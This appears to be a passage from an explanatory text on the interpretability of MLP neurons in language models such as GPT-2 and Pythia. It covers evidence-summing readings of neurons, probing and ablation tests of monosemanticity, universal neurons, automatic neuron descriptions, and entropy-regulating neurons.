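Adding log-odds works when a neuron combines evidence about one property, but not when it should respond only if two different properties are both present. Suppose two independent properties have log-odds of 3 (a probability of 0.95) and −3 (0.05). The probability that both are present is about 0.045, but adding their log-odds gives 0, or a probability of 0.5.

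### When the log-odds reading fails

The cues have to be independent within French text and within non-French text. If two cues always occur together, seeing both is no more informative than seeing one. The correct probability is then 0.33, but the gate in the example would still open to 0.97. Training could fix this by halving both weights, but then neither weight would match its cue's own likelihood ratio, and a reader couldn't tell from one weight alone how strong its cue is as evidence.

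In a transformer, correlated cues are probably the normal case. The same word can reach a neuron through the token embedding, through several attention heads and through earlier neurons that respond to it. Coppola makes the equivalent point about networks of probabilistic beliefs, where adding log-odds is exact only if no variable can influence the same node along two paths. (Coppola's larger claim, that transformers carry out Bayesian inference, is about models with sigmoid activations and does not cover GELU.)

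Some properties also depend on how cues combine, which a weighted sum cannot express. Lowe and colleagues trained a small network with hidden layers of four and two neurons to tell whether an even number of its four inputs was positive. No single input is evidence for either answer. The network reached 60% accuracy with ReLU neurons and 100% with neurons designed to compare two inputs. Making the ReLU network wider or deeper helped, so ordinary neurons can together handle cases that one neuron's weighted sum cannot.

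Training adjusts the whole model to predict the next token, and doesn't require any neuron to output a probability. A neuron's threshold ends up wherever its output is most useful to the rest of the model. If firing by mistake does little harm, the threshold could be far below even odds. The log-odds reading explains why adding up evidence and applying a threshold is a sensible way to detect something, but the numbers in a trained neuron need not be log-odds of anything.

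### Evidence from a whole passage

*Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (Gibson, 2025) traces the evidence for some first-layer neurons in GPT-2 small back to individual words. It does this by taking apart the attention heads that come before the neurons.

A head gives each earlier token a share of its attention. Gibson approximates this share as a factor for the token's position times a factor for its content, divided by a total over all the tokens so that the shares add up to 1. The total causes the same difficulty as LayerNorm's σ, since it makes each token's share depend on all the others. But six of the twelve heads in the first layer spread their attention widely and pay little regard to content. Their totals average over so many tokens that they stay fairly constant. Gibson therefore measured them once, on a single calibration text, and treated them as fixed. The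 six heads' combined contribution to a neuron's pre-activation is then approximately

p_1 e(token 1) + p_2 e(token 2) + p_3 e(token 3) + …

where p depends only on a token's position, and e(token) is a number that one can calculate for every token in the vocabulary from the model's weights. Sorting the vocabulary by e shows which words count for the neuron and which count against it.

For neuron 704, the words at the top include "British", "London", "favour", "colour", "whilst" and "NHS", along with fragments such as "isation" and "organis". The words at the bottom include "color", "favor", "mom", "gotten", "Texas", "GOP" and "baseball". Gibson labels it a neuron for Commonwealth rather than American English. The lists mix spelling with subject matter, so an American article about the NHS would also supply some evidence for Commonwealth English. The neuron did not fire on the calibration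 text, so Gibson found it from the weights, not from text that activates it. The same procedure found neurons for astronomy, religious texts and computer code, and hundreds of context-sensitive neurons in all.

Gibson checked the approximation against the six heads' real contribution on 1,000 web texts. The median correlation across the neurons was 0.95, and the approximation typically missed about 14% of the variance. It did worse on texts with an unusual share of very common words such as "the" and "of", because some heads give those words more weight, so their totals shift. On the Bible, for instance, it consistently underestimated the evidence for the religion neuron. The analysis also fixes the current word as "the" and covers only these six heads, so it describes the evidence from context but does not by itself predict whether the neuron will fire. It applies only to the first layer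 and would be hard to extend to models like Pythia, which encode position by rotating vectors inside the attention heads.

Neuron 704 comes close to the soft-threshold reading, with words on both sides adding to or subtracting from a running total. One difference from the log-odds version is that the neuron receives an average over the passage, because a head's shares of attention add up to 1. Ten independent British spellings should shift the log-odds ten times as far as one, however long the text is. For neuron 704, doubling the length of a text without changing its proportion of British words leaves the evidence about the same.

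### What single weights contribute

We can also split the pre-activation by coordinate, with one term for each of the neuron's input weights. This is not very promising for GPT-2, because there is no particular reason to expect individual coordinates of its residual stream to be meaningful. It makes more sense in weight-sparse transformers, which are trained so that most weights are exactly zero. Rotating the residual stream would make many of these zero weights nonzero, so the choice of coordinates matters in these models.

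Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, test whether a short description can say when a single weight matters. The test has three steps:

1. Set the weight to zero everywhere and find the tokens where the model's predictions change most.
2. Have a language model look at these tokens, with eight tokens of context on either side, and write 100 candidate descriptions. Each is a small Python function that is true or false at every position in a text, such as "this token is 'import' or 'from'".
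3. Restore the weight only where the description is true, and see how much of the damage disappears.

The damage is the increase in the model's prediction loss, and the share that disappears is the recovery:

recovery = 1 − (loss with the weight restored there − original loss) / (loss without the weight − original loss)

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim then run the reverse test, restoring the weight only where the description is false. They require a recovery of at least 0.75 in step 3 and at most 0.25 in the reverse test. The description must also be true at no more than half of all positions, which rules out descriptions that succeed by covering nearly everything. A description that picked positions at random would recover about the same share of the damage as the share of positions it picked, so under this limit it could recover at most about 0.5.

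For one weight in a sparse model of Python code, the description "'import' or 'from'" recovered 100% of the damage, and the reverse test recovered none. Results for most weights were worse. The table gives the share of nonzero MLP weights that passed in two sparse and two ordinary (dense) models.

| Model | Same text | New text | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
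| Sparse, simple stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, simple stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m (dense) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

"Same text" means the text the descriptions came from, and "new text" means a separate sample. For the robust rate, they scored each description on ten further samples and counted the weight only if the average score reliably passed. The dense models lost almost all of their apparent successes under this stricter test. The four models ranked in the same order whichever of four language models wrote the descriptions, although the rates varied by up to 30 percentage points.

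The low rates for the dense models are not strong evidence against reading their neurons as detectors, because a neuron can respond to a clear property through a read direction spread over hundreds of coordinates, none of which means anything alone. The rates for the sparse models may also be too low, because the descriptions can refer only to nearby tokens, not to meaning. For example, one weight in the Python model helps stop it from closing a quotation too early. The best description that used only the current token scored −0.98, but allowing descriptions to use tokens up to eight positions back raised the score to 0.83.

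### A speech-verb neuron, weight by weight

The most detailed example is neuron 2461, a GELU neuron in the sparse story model. Its average pre-activation is −2.0, with a standard deviation of 1.1, so it is normally off. Its highest pre-activations, between 3.5 and 3.9, are on verbs of speech such as "announced", "whispered" and "said", which make it look like a speech-verb detector. The lowest, around −7, are mostly on "is" and "are".

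The neuron has 86 nonzero input weights. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim examined the 20 with the largest effects and sorted them into five groups. The effects of the other 66 were too small to measure.

| Group | Weights | Where they matter |
|---|---|---|
| Speech-verb activators | 6 | "said", "roared", "whispered", "called", "wondered", "shouted" |
| Mental-verb suppressors | 3 | "thought", "believed", "understood", "thanks" |
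| Modal-verb suppressor | 1 | "would", "could" |
| Punctuation gates | 7 | commas and full stops between clauses |
| Specific-token gates | 3 | "as", "called out", verbs of physical action |

The suppressors make sense if the neuron is adding up evidence. "She thought" and "she said" occur in similar places in a story, so the neuron's evidence for speech verbs will partly apply to "thought" as well, and the negative terms cancel it. These weights must sometimes act when the pre-activation is near or above the threshold, because GELU is almost flat far below zero. A weight that only pushed the pre-activation from −4 to −6 would have barely affected the model's predictions and would not have shown up in the test.

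The largest group of weights concerns punctuation, which the label "speech-verb detector" leaves out. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim think these weights explain much of the neuron's strong negative response to "is" and "are", because in these stories the two words tend to come shortly after a comma or full stop. They do not test this explanation separately.

Some of the table's groupings are also looser than they look. The modal-verb suppressor recovered only 0.27 and failed the test, but it is in the table because its description fits with those of similar weights. The weight for "as" recovered 1.22, and elsewhere in the study values above 1 are a sign that an effect is too small to measure reliably. The test also establishes only when a weight matters, not whether it raises or lowers the pre-activation. That depends on the sign of the weight and the sign of the coordinate it multiplies, and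 the description includes neither sign.

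## Testing whether one neuron detects one feature

A neuron's weights can suggest what it detects, as they did for the Commonwealth English neuron in GPT-2 small. Most researchers start instead with the text on which a neuron fires. Calling a neuron a French detector implies that it fires on French and little else, and usually that the model uses it. Tests of such a label range from reading a few examples to removing the neuron from the model.

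### The strongest examples

The easiest test is to run the model over a large collection of text, rank every token by the neuron's activation, and read the passages around the top 20 or so. If they are all in French, the researcher labels the neuron "French".

In a collection of 300 million tokens, the top 20 are only one token in 15 million, and they are an unusual sample. Because GELU has no upper limit, they are the inputs that supply the most evidence, which may not be the kinds of input that most often push the neuron over its threshold. If one rare phrase gives a neuron a pre-activation of 6 and fifty other phrases give it 3, the neuron fires on all 51, but the top 20 will all be the rare phrase once it has occurred 20 times.

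Gurnee and colleagues' 2023 probing study describes neuron 111 in layer 1 (N111) of the smallest Pythia model, which fires on both "prime factors" and "International Coven". Over 300 million tokens, it fired on many unrelated phrases. But over 10 billion tokens of Pythia's training text, 16 of its top 20 activations were on the letters "he" in German words beginning with "Schönhe". Anyone who saw only those 20 activations would think N111 detects one fragment of German.

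The choice of text matters too. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) used BERT, an older language model from Google, to turn about 625,000 sentences each into a vector of 768 numbers. For single coordinates, they read the ten sentences with the highest values in each of four collections. For coordinate 221, the top sentences from the question site Quora asked about the meaning of songs. Those from Wikipedia described historical events and began with a date, and those from novels described people pulling things out of pockets and briefcases.

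Two annotators both found a pattern in 80% of the top-ten lists, compared with 14% of lists of random sentences, so they were not just imagining the patterns. But the pattern usually depended on the collection, and each coordinate showed 2.5 different patterns on average. Lists for random directions in the same space had patterns about as often, in 82% of cases.

Bolukbasi and colleagues explain this by how BERT arranges sentences in its embedding space. Sentences with similar meanings lie close together, and each collection of text occupies its own region. The sentences furthest along any direction therefore tend to be neighbours, and they look alike even if the direction represents nothing. The researchers call this an interpretability illusion and recommend testing every label on several collections.

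Their "neurons" are coordinates of BERT's final output vector, not neurons in an MLP layer. There was never much reason to expect these coordinates to be more meaningful than random directions, so the comparison with random directions does not apply to MLP neurons. The warning about top examples still applies, as N111 shows.

### Average activation per token

A better test uses the neuron's whole range of activations. For each token in the vocabulary, researchers average the neuron's activation over every occurrence of that token, then rank the tokens by this average.

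Gurnee and colleagues had found neurons that seemed to detect athletes from particular sports. The averages showed that most of these neurons responded to many kinds of words about the sport, including the athletes' names. The exception was the supposed hockey-player neuron, which appears to respond to Canada. It presumably looked like a hockey neuron because so many hockey players are Canadian.

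This test is weak because averaging removes the context. N111 fires on "factors" when the word before it is "prime". If "prime" comes before one in a hundred occurrences of "factors", and the activation is 3 there and about 0 elsewhere, the average for "factors" is only about 0.03. One remedy is to compute separate averages for each kind of text. This reveals the neuron for "return" in Go code, because an average over all programming languages would mix the cases where it fires with many more where it doesn't.

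### The 1-sparse probe

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to predict a labelled feature, such as whether text is in French, from a model's activations. They can use it to find neurons that carry that feature. A k-sparse probe can use at most k neurons, so a 1-sparse probe uses only one. It classifies text as French or not French by which side of a cut-off that neuron's activation falls on.

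Gurnee and colleagues trained sparse probes for more than 100 features in seven Pythia models, which ranged from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They shortlisted the neurons whose average activation differed most between examples with and without the feature, selected the best from these, and tested the resulting probe on new examples. They scored it with three standard measures:

precision = true positives / (true positives + false positives)

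recall = true positives / (true positives + false negatives)

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For a French neuron, precision is the share of its firings that are on French tokens, and recall is the share of French tokens on which it fires. F1 is high only if both are high. A neuron that fires on a tenth of French tokens and never on anything else has a precision of 1, a recall of 0.1 and an F1 of 0.18.

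When F1 is low, precision and recall can suggest what is wrong with the label. High recall with low precision suggests that the neuron detects something broader than the label. In Pythia 6.9B, for example, neuron 8915 in layer 8 fired on all the passive verbs, but also on prepositions next to them and on past participles that modify a noun, like "written" in "a letter written in haste". High precision with low recall suggests that the neuron detects something narrower. Neuron 7566 in layer 9 responded to most verbs, especially infinitives, but not to passive verbs or several other kinds.

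Low precision has a second possible cause, which is that the neuron is polysemantic. The numbers cannot distinguish one broad feature from several unrelated ones, so someone still has to look at the false positives. Nor does a low F1 for every single neuron mean that the model lacks the feature. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of living female soccer players. A model could easily represent them with one neuron for being alive, one for being female and one for soccer, and no 1-sparse probe would do well. (Probes with larger k can find such combinations.)

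The result also depends heavily on the examples without the feature. If the data for a "politician" probe contain only the names of politicians and other people, a neuron that responds to anything political will pass the test. If the data contain politicians' names and random words, a neuron that responds to people's names will pass, because few random words are names.

Even with well-chosen examples, precision depends on how common the feature is. Consider a neuron that fires on 95% of French tokens and 1% of all other tokens:

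| Share of French in the test data | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| 1% | 0.49 | 0.95 | 0.65 |

Both rows describe the same neuron. On balanced data it looks like an almost perfect detector of French, but in ordinary text that is 1% French, about half of its firings would be on text that isn't French.

### The full distribution of activations

When Gurnee and colleagues probed for the titles of research papers, they found one neuron that separated title tokens from other tokens with an F1 above 0.95. The separation also looked convincing in plots that scaled the activation distributions of the two groups to the same total. But tokens outside paper titles are far more numerous, so a small fraction of them can outnumber all the title tokens. When the researchers plotted raw counts, paper titles accounted for less than half of the neuron's activations.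 The rest were on section titles.

The correction is minor here because "title" is a good label, but the same method could just as easily have hidden an unrelated feature. A random sample of non-title tokens will contain very few examples of any particular rare feature, so the probe can misclassify all of them with little effect on its score. Checking the full distribution means recording the neuron's activation on every token of a large collection, then reading examples from across its range, including moderate activations.

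### Context neurons and ablation

The best candidates for monosemantic neurons in the 2023 study were context neurons, which respond to a property of a whole passage, such as its language. Gurnee and colleagues expected to find them because such a property helps predict nearly every token in the passage. Dedicating a whole neuron to it could therefore be worthwhile, since this would keep the signal free of interference.

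They probed for the languages of European Parliament proceedings, the programming languages of files on GitHub, and the sources of documents in Pythia's training text. Because the labels applied to whole passages, they trained each probe on a neuron's average activation over a passage. A neuron that fires only on French nouns could pass this test, so they then recorded the activations on individual tokens. Their three main example neurons fire almost only on French, Go code and US patent office documents, respectively.

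The French neuron also fires in other languages on French names and on words strongly associated with France. Many programming-language neurons do not fire inside comments, which are usually in English. Whether these are errors depends on whether we count a French name in an English sentence as French and a comment as code.

All the tests so far measure correlation. Gurnee and colleagues also zero-ablated each of these neurons and measured the change in the model's prediction loss. Zero is a fairly natural choice because the activation of each neuron is usually close to 0. The loss rose in the neuron's own context and hardly changed elsewhere. This is good evidence that the model uses the French neuron mainly for French.

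The effect was much smaller in the larger model. Ablating one French neuron raised the loss on French text by an average of 8% in the 70-million-parameter model, which has about 12,000 neurons, but by only 0.2% in the 6.9-billion-parameter model, which has about 524,000. The larger model has about 43 times as many neurons, and the effect was 40 times smaller. The two ratios probably match partly by coincidence, but they are consistent with the number of neurons that carry information about French growing in proportion to the total number of neurons.

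The extra neurons need not be copies. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that larger models often split a broad feature into narrower ones. A small model might have one neuron for words in capitals, where a large model has separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in Python code and words capitalized for emphasis online. A French feature could split in the same way. Attention heads could also supply later layers with evidence of French directly from the surrounding words. Ablating one neuron cannot distinguish between these explanations.

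A small effect from ablating a neuron doesn't refute its label. In the journal version of the universal neurons study, Gurnee and colleagues warn that ablating single neurons can mislead when several similar neurons perform the same function, or when two neurons consistently cancel each other out. Ablating the whole group at once would be a better test, but it requires knowing which neurons belong to the group. A large effect on French doesn't prove that the neuron is monosemantic either, since ablation can reveal a second feature only if the test text contains it.

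### Neurons that recur across training runs

Another approach is to look for neurons that are likely to be monosemantic before labelling them. If a neuron responds to several unrelated features, the combination is probably an accident of training. A second model trained from different starting weights is unlikely to repeat it, since even 10,000 features, for example, can form about 50 million pairs. A neuron for a single important feature is much more likely to have a counterpart in the second model. Gurnee and colleagues give this as a reason to expect universal neurons, which recur across models, to be monosemantic.

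Gurnee and colleagues (2024) compared five GPT-2 models and called a neuron universal if its correlation with its best match in each of the other four models averaged more than 0.5 above the rotated baseline. Roughly 1% of neurons in GPT-2 medium and 4% in GPT-2 small met this standard, as did 1.3% in Pythia 160M.

The cut-off is arbitrary, and the percentages depend on it. In *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison for GPT-2 small on 5 million tokens, three quarters of the way through training. They found 11.3% of neurons to be universal with a cut-off of 0.4, 5.7% with 0.5 and 2.4% with 0.6.

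How many universal neurons have a clear meaning is less certain. The 2024 study reports that they usually do, but it doesn't give a percentage. It sorts the interpretable ones into families:

| Family | What the neurons respond to |
|---|---|
| Unigram (the most common) | One particular word or piece of a word |
| Alphabet | A single letter, and less strongly tokens that begin with it |
| Previous token | A property of the token before, such as containing a comma |
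| Position | How far into the text the token is |
| Syntax | Negation, plurals, verb forms |
| Semantic | A topic or kind of text, such as places in Japan or medical abstracts |

For 18 of the 26 letters of the alphabet, there was at least one universal neuron.

To sort neurons into families, Gurnee and colleagues wrote several hundred automatic tests. Each test marks every token as having some property or not, for example containing a digit. The score is the share of the variance in a neuron's activation that the property accounts for:

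score = 1 − ((1 − β) × variance without the property + β × variance with it) / total variance

β is the share of tokens that have the property. Unlike a list of top examples, this score drops when a neuron also responds to something else. Suppose that 1% of tokens contain a digit, and that the neuron's activation averages 3 on them (standard deviation 1) and 0 on all others (standard deviation 0.1). The score is then 0.82. If the neuron also responds equally strongly to an unrelated 1% of tokens, the score for digits falls to 0.42, even though its response to digits has not changed.

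The tests can find only properties that someone thought to write down. Topics are especially hard to label automatically, and Gurnee and colleagues expect they missed many interpretable neurons for this reason. A neuron with a clear meaning may also appear in only one training run, so the share of interpretable neurons could be higher than the 1 to 5%.

Universal neurons often have near-duplicates within the same model. GPT-2 medium, for example, had 105 neurons that responded to the beginning-of-text marker. Their activations were similar, but very few had nearly identical weights. One possible explanation is that these neurons make separate, slightly noisy estimates of the same feature, which the model can average. Another is that they all respond to one common feature, and each also responds to its own set of rare ones. In that case they would be polysemantic, and the comparison across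 models would have missed it because rare features barely affect a correlation over 100 million tokens.

Nandan and colleagues also followed universal neurons through training. More than 80% of the neurons that were universal at one checkpoint were still universal at the next. Setting all universal neurons to 0 changed the model's predictions far more than setting all the other neurons to 0. Taken literally, this would mean that GPT-2 small can do without about 94% of its MLP neurons. That is surprising enough to need confirmation, particularly because much of the effect came from universal neurons in the first layer. The result is evidence that universal neurons are important, but not that each one detects one feature.

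### Automatic descriptions

GPT-2 small has 36,864 neurons, and larger models have many more, so nobody can check them all by hand. In 2023, OpenAI had GPT-4 describe all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) summarises the method:

1. GPT-4 reads five passages of 64 tokens that activate the neuron strongly, and writes a short description of what they have in common.
2. GPT-4 receives only the description and predicts the neuron's activation on each token of other passages.
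3. The score is the correlation between the predicted and the actual activations.

Only about 1,000 neurons, or 0.33%, scored 0.8 or more. The review *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) says the descriptions did not capture the behaviour of the vast majority of neurons.

This result counts against the idea that each neuron detects one feature, but it does not mean that 99.67% of neurons are uninterpretable. A low score can also come from a bad description or poor predictions. Each neuron gets only one description, and that description inherits all the problems of the top examples it is based on.

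High-scoring descriptions can also be wrong. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested the descriptions in which GPT-4 was most confident. They checked whether each neuron activated on all the text that referred to the described concept (recall) and on no other text (precision). They also intervened on the neurons to see whether the model used them to represent the concept. The descriptions had high error rates, and the interventions showed little or no causal effect.

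More recent work has found a problem with the scoring itself. Some of OpenAI's scoring passages activate the neuron strongly, and the rest are chosen at random. A predictor can therefore get a fair correlation just by knowing which passages are which, without knowing which tokens in them matter. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, measured this effect on 400 of the GPT-2 XL neurons. OpenAI's files list the five strongest passages first. A rule that predicts 1 for every token in those five passages and 0 everywhere else scored 0.227 on average, while GPT-4's predictions scored 0.160. The rule did better on 287 of the 400 neurons without using the descriptions or the text.

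GPT-4 did not see the order of the passages, so it did not use this shortcut. The descriptions also contain some information. When Chen gave the same task to Jev, a commercial model that chooses between fixed answers, it scored 0.197 with the correct descriptions and 0.017 with descriptions of other neurons. But a score of about 0.2 is very weak evidence that a description captures a neuron well, because a rule that doesn't use the description can score higher.

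The choice of passages seems to cause more problems than the use of correlation. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) compared 17 ways of scoring descriptions of units in GPT-2 small and GPT-2 XL, using cases with known correct answers. Plain correlation ranked first for both models, while correlation on a mixture of top-activating and random passages ranked 15th.

Other recent methods drop the assumption that each neuron needs only one description. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025), for example, gives several descriptions of neuron 3815 in the last layer of GPT-2 XL, including numbers and time periods, personal experiences or opinions, and the indefinite article. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) has a language model list everything that a neuron's top examples might have in common, split the list into single conditions, and group the similar ones. The model then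 rewrites each group's description several times, using each attempt's score as feedback.

The method found an average of about 5 concepts per neuron in Llama 3.1 8B and just over 2 in Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3 4B. The final descriptions scored between 0.39 and 0.66 on average, depending on the model and layer, and the rewriting contributed 0.05 to 0.10 of that. The number of concepts depends partly on how finely the method divides the conditions, so it is not a direct count of features. All three models have gated neurons, so the figures may not apply to plain GELU neurons.

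Neurons also tend to get worse descriptions than the units of sparse autoencoders, separately trained networks that rewrite a model's activations as sums of a few learned directions. In one layer of Gemma 3 270M, *DUNE* (2026) reports an automatic description score of 63.4 for the unmodified model and between 73 and 80 for three sparse autoencoders. However, sparse autoencoders reproduce a model's activations only approximately. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives this as one reason for returning to the model's own neurons. It reports that about 100 of them were enough to control whether Llama 3.1 8B chose a singular or a plural verb.

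## What a neuron does to the output when it fires

A neuron's write direction is fixed, so stronger evidence changes only how far the neuron moves the residual stream in that direction. A neuron just above its threshold pushes the model's predictions the same way as when it is far above the threshold, but less strongly.

### Reading the write direction through the unembedding

After its last block, GPT-2 small applies a final LayerNorm to the residual stream and multiplies the result by the unembedding matrix, W_U. This matrix has one row of 768 numbers for each of the 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary. The product contains one score, or logit, for each token that could come next. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing by the total.

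Because the stream is a sum, neuron i makes a separate direct contribution to the logits:

a_i (W_U w_i) / σ

Here σ is the final LayerNorm's divisor, and W_U includes that LayerNorm's gain. The vector W_U w_i has one number per token and depends only on the weights. Sorting the vocabulary by these numbers shows which tokens' logits the neuron raises and which it lowers.

Only differences between logits matter, because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. If a neuron adds 3 to one token's logit and nothing to the others, it multiplies that token's odds by e³, or about 20. A token with a probability of 1% goes up to about 17%, while one at 90% only goes up to 99.4%.

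In a model with one layer, this is nearly a complete account of what a neuron does, because only the final LayerNorm and the unembedding come after it. In the *Softmax Linear Units* paper, Elhage and colleagues used this to check a neuron that fires on base64, a way of encoding data as strings of letters and digits that often appears in web addresses. The neuron raises tokens that occur in random mixed-case strings and lowers common English words. The text that activates the neuron and the tokens it promotes therefore support the same label. (The model uses an activation function called SoLU instead of GELU, with an extra LayerNorm after it, but the unembedding step is the same.)

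The method also works well for many neurons near the end of deeper models. One neuron in the last layer of a larger SoLU model fires on the token "st" and raises the logit of "rag", which helps the model spell "stragglers" as "st", "rag", "glers". Another fires on "n" and raises the logit of "app", which helps it spell "nappies". Elhage and colleagues interpret such neurons as converting a word that the model represents internally into the tokens it has to output.

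Checking which tokens a neuron raises can also correct a label based on the text that activates it. In their 2023 probing study, Gurnee and colleagues found neurons in Pythia that always fire on punctuation at the end of a sentence. These neurons raise most capitalised tokens and lower most lowercase ones. But the lowercase tokens they raise most include "amazon" and "wordpress", which suggests that they also help with web addresses, where a full stop doesn't end a sentence. The capitalised tokens they raise most are words like "Finally" and "However", while they lower some others, including proper nouns and chemical symbols.

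### Neurons that lower what they detect

In their 2024 study of universal neurons, Gurnee and colleagues sorted neurons by the shape of their effects on the vocabulary:

| Type | Effect on the logits | Example in GPT-2 medium |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Raises a small set of related tokens | Years from 1700 to 2050 |
| Suppression | Lowers a small set of related tokens | Tokens containing an opening bracket |
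| Partition | Raises one large part of the vocabulary and lowers the rest | Raises tokens that begin with a space |

Almost all the universal neurons in later layers belonged to one of these types. Prediction neurons became more common from about halfway through the model until near the end, where suppression neurons outnumbered them. The pattern was nearly the same in five GPT-2 medium models with different starting weights, and similar in five Pythia models.

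Suppression neurons fire far more often when the next token belongs to the set they suppress. For example, a neuron that lowers the probability of years fires most often just before a year. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that it fires when a year is plausible but not certain, and that the model combines several prediction and suppression neurons into a better-calibrated estimate. Knowing what a neuron detects is therefore not enough to tell whether it raises or lowers the probability of those tokens. Someone who saw only the text that activates this neuron might reasonably but wrongly expect it to make years more likely.

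### Effects through later layers

In a deep model, a neuron's output also becomes evidence for later neurons and can change where later attention heads attend. The unembedding doesn't show these indirect effects. A neuron in an early layer can matter a great deal without having a clear direct effect on any token, as the ablations by Nandan and colleagues suggest.

Gurnee and colleagues traced one such indirect effect in GPT-2 medium. Attention heads often put nearly all their attention on the marker at the beginning of the text. This effectively turns a head off, because its shares of attention add up to 1 and the marker usually adds very little to its output. For the median head, the output vector for the marker is about 19 times shorter than the average for other tokens. Neuron 3594 in layer 4 writes in a direction that makes one head in layer 5 attend more to the marker. When the researchers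 removed the neuron's contribution from that head's input, the head attended less to the marker and its output grew. A list of the tokens whose scores the neuron raises would not have shown this effect.

### Entropy neurons

Token effects don't fully describe entropy neurons, even in the last MLP layer, where neurons have no later layers to influence. Gurnee and colleagues found the first entropy neuron by looking for neurons with unusually large weights. Training penalises large weights, so a neuron that has them is presumably useful. Neuron 945 in the last layer of GPT-2 medium had the 15th-largest weights in the model, but its effects on the logits varied less from token to token than those of any other neuron, which would usually suggest that it did almost nothing.

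A neuron can change the output through σ, the standard deviation by which the final LayerNorm divides the residual stream. Suppose that the two leading tokens have logits of 4 and 2, so the odds between them are e², or 7.4 to 1. A neuron then adds a long vector in a direction that the unembedding ignores. This favours no token, but it lengthens the stream and so raises σ. If σ becomes 1.5 times as large, the logits shrink to 2.67 and 1.33, and the odds fall to 3.8 to 1. The order of the tokens is unchanged, but the model is less confident, and its output distribution has higher entropy.

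When Gurnee and colleagues fixed neuron 945's activation at increasingly high values, σ rose sharply and the ranking of the correct token hardly changed. Entropy rose on average, but in some cases it fell. They also found a neuron in the previous layer that writes in nearly the opposite direction (a cosine of −0.89) and lowers entropy. They warned that fixing a neuron at artificial values doesn't show that the model normally uses it to control confidence.

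Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, tested the mechanism on ordinary text. They chose six last-layer neurons in GPT-2 small that had large write weights and very even effects on the logits. They mean-ablated each neuron and measured the absolute change in loss on each token, once letting σ change (the total effect) and once holding it fixed (the direct effect). For 100 randomly chosen neurons, the two effects were about the same. For the six entropy neurons, the direct effect was much smaller than the total effect.

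Stolfo and colleagues also explained how a neuron can write so much without affecting the logits. A singular value decomposition of the unembedding matrix splits the residual stream into 768 perpendicular directions and gives the factor by which the unembedding stretches or shrinks each one. For GPT-2 small, these factors drop sharply to nearly zero around the 755th direction. The last dozen or so directions therefore have almost no effect on the logits, and the six entropy neurons write almost exclusively into these. They found similar neurons in GPT-2 medium, two Pythia models, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B.

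Baroni and colleagues later removed the mechanism from GPT-2 medium by taking out LayerNorm, which made σ a constant. Mean-ablating each of the three strongest entropy neurons raised the loss in the original model but had no effect in the version without LayerNorm. Some of this change came from the extra training, because the neurons' effect also shrank, but did not disappear, in a copy that had the same training and kept LayerNorm. The model without LayerNorm was also overconfident, though Baroni and colleagues suspect that losing the effect of these neurons was not the only reason.

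Neuron 2378 in the last layer of GPT-2 small, an entropy neuron, slightly increases the loss when the model is right and prevents very large losses when the model is confidently wrong. In one web text, for example, the model confidently predicted "otherapy" after "Skin Peeling and Mes", but the author had misspelled the word as "Mesotheraphy". The neuron was active at that point and reduced the loss from the wrong prediction.

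The same neuron responds to repetition. Stolfo and colleagues gave the model 100-token passages, each shown twice in a row. During the second copy, the model could predict the next token with high confidence, and neuron 2378 became more active. Limiting its activation to the average from the first copy reduced the entropy of the predictions by up to 70%. Turning off three attention heads that detect repeated text brought the neuron's activation close to its level in the first copy. Neuron 2378 therefore fits the soft-threshold reading on the input side, where it responds to evidence that the text is repeating, and its output changes how confident the model is in whatever it was going to predict.

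Some neurons also regulate confidence through the logits themselves. Stolfo and colleagues found neurons in Pythia 410M that move the predictions towards or away from the overall frequencies of tokens in the training text. One of them, neuron 417 in the last layer, lowers the logits of common tokens and raises those of rare ones. This brings the predictions closer to the overall frequencies, apparently because the model otherwise predicts common tokens more often than their frequency justifies. The list of tokens the neuron raises and lowers is correct, but it is easy to misread as a sign that the neuron moves the predictions away from those frequencies.

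### Does firing act as a switch?

So far, we have treated a neuron's activation as an amount that scales its write direction. *The Discrete Charm of the MLP* (Balogh, 2026) proposes that whether a neuron fires can matter more than how strongly it fires. On this view, the boundary between GELU's flat and nearly straight regions lets neurons make binary decisions about which tokens need nonlinear processing.

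Balogh fitted the best linear approximation to each MLP layer of GPT-2 small, using 500,000 tokens of Wikipedia text, and used the remaining error to measure how much nonlinear processing each token received. In layer 11, the last layer, seven neurons fired on most tokens but much less often on the most nonlinear ones. Neuron 2123 did the opposite, firing on 0.4% of tokens in the most linear quarter and 80.7% of tokens in the most nonlinear twentieth, counting an activation above 0.1 as firing. Balogh calls the seven "default-ON" neurons and neuron 2123 an "exception handler".

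To test whether this pattern matters, Balogh grouped the tokens by how many of the seven default neurons fired, and then removed the whole layer's output for each group:

| Default neurons firing | N2123 fires | Size of the layer's output | Rise in perplexity without the layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94.7% | 194 | 43.3% |
| 1 | 83.6% | 156 | 32.6% |
| 2 | 56.5% | 126 | 31.6% |
| 3 | 24.4% | 102 | 26.7% |
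| 4 | 10.3% | 89 | 19.1% |
| 5 | 4.5% | 82 | 17.6% |
| 6 | 1.4% | 76 | 14.7% |
| 7 | 0.5% | 70 | 10.1% |

The pattern comes from training, since an untrained model did not have it. None of 1,000 random sets of eight neurons with roughly similar firing rates showed as large a change in firing from top to bottom.

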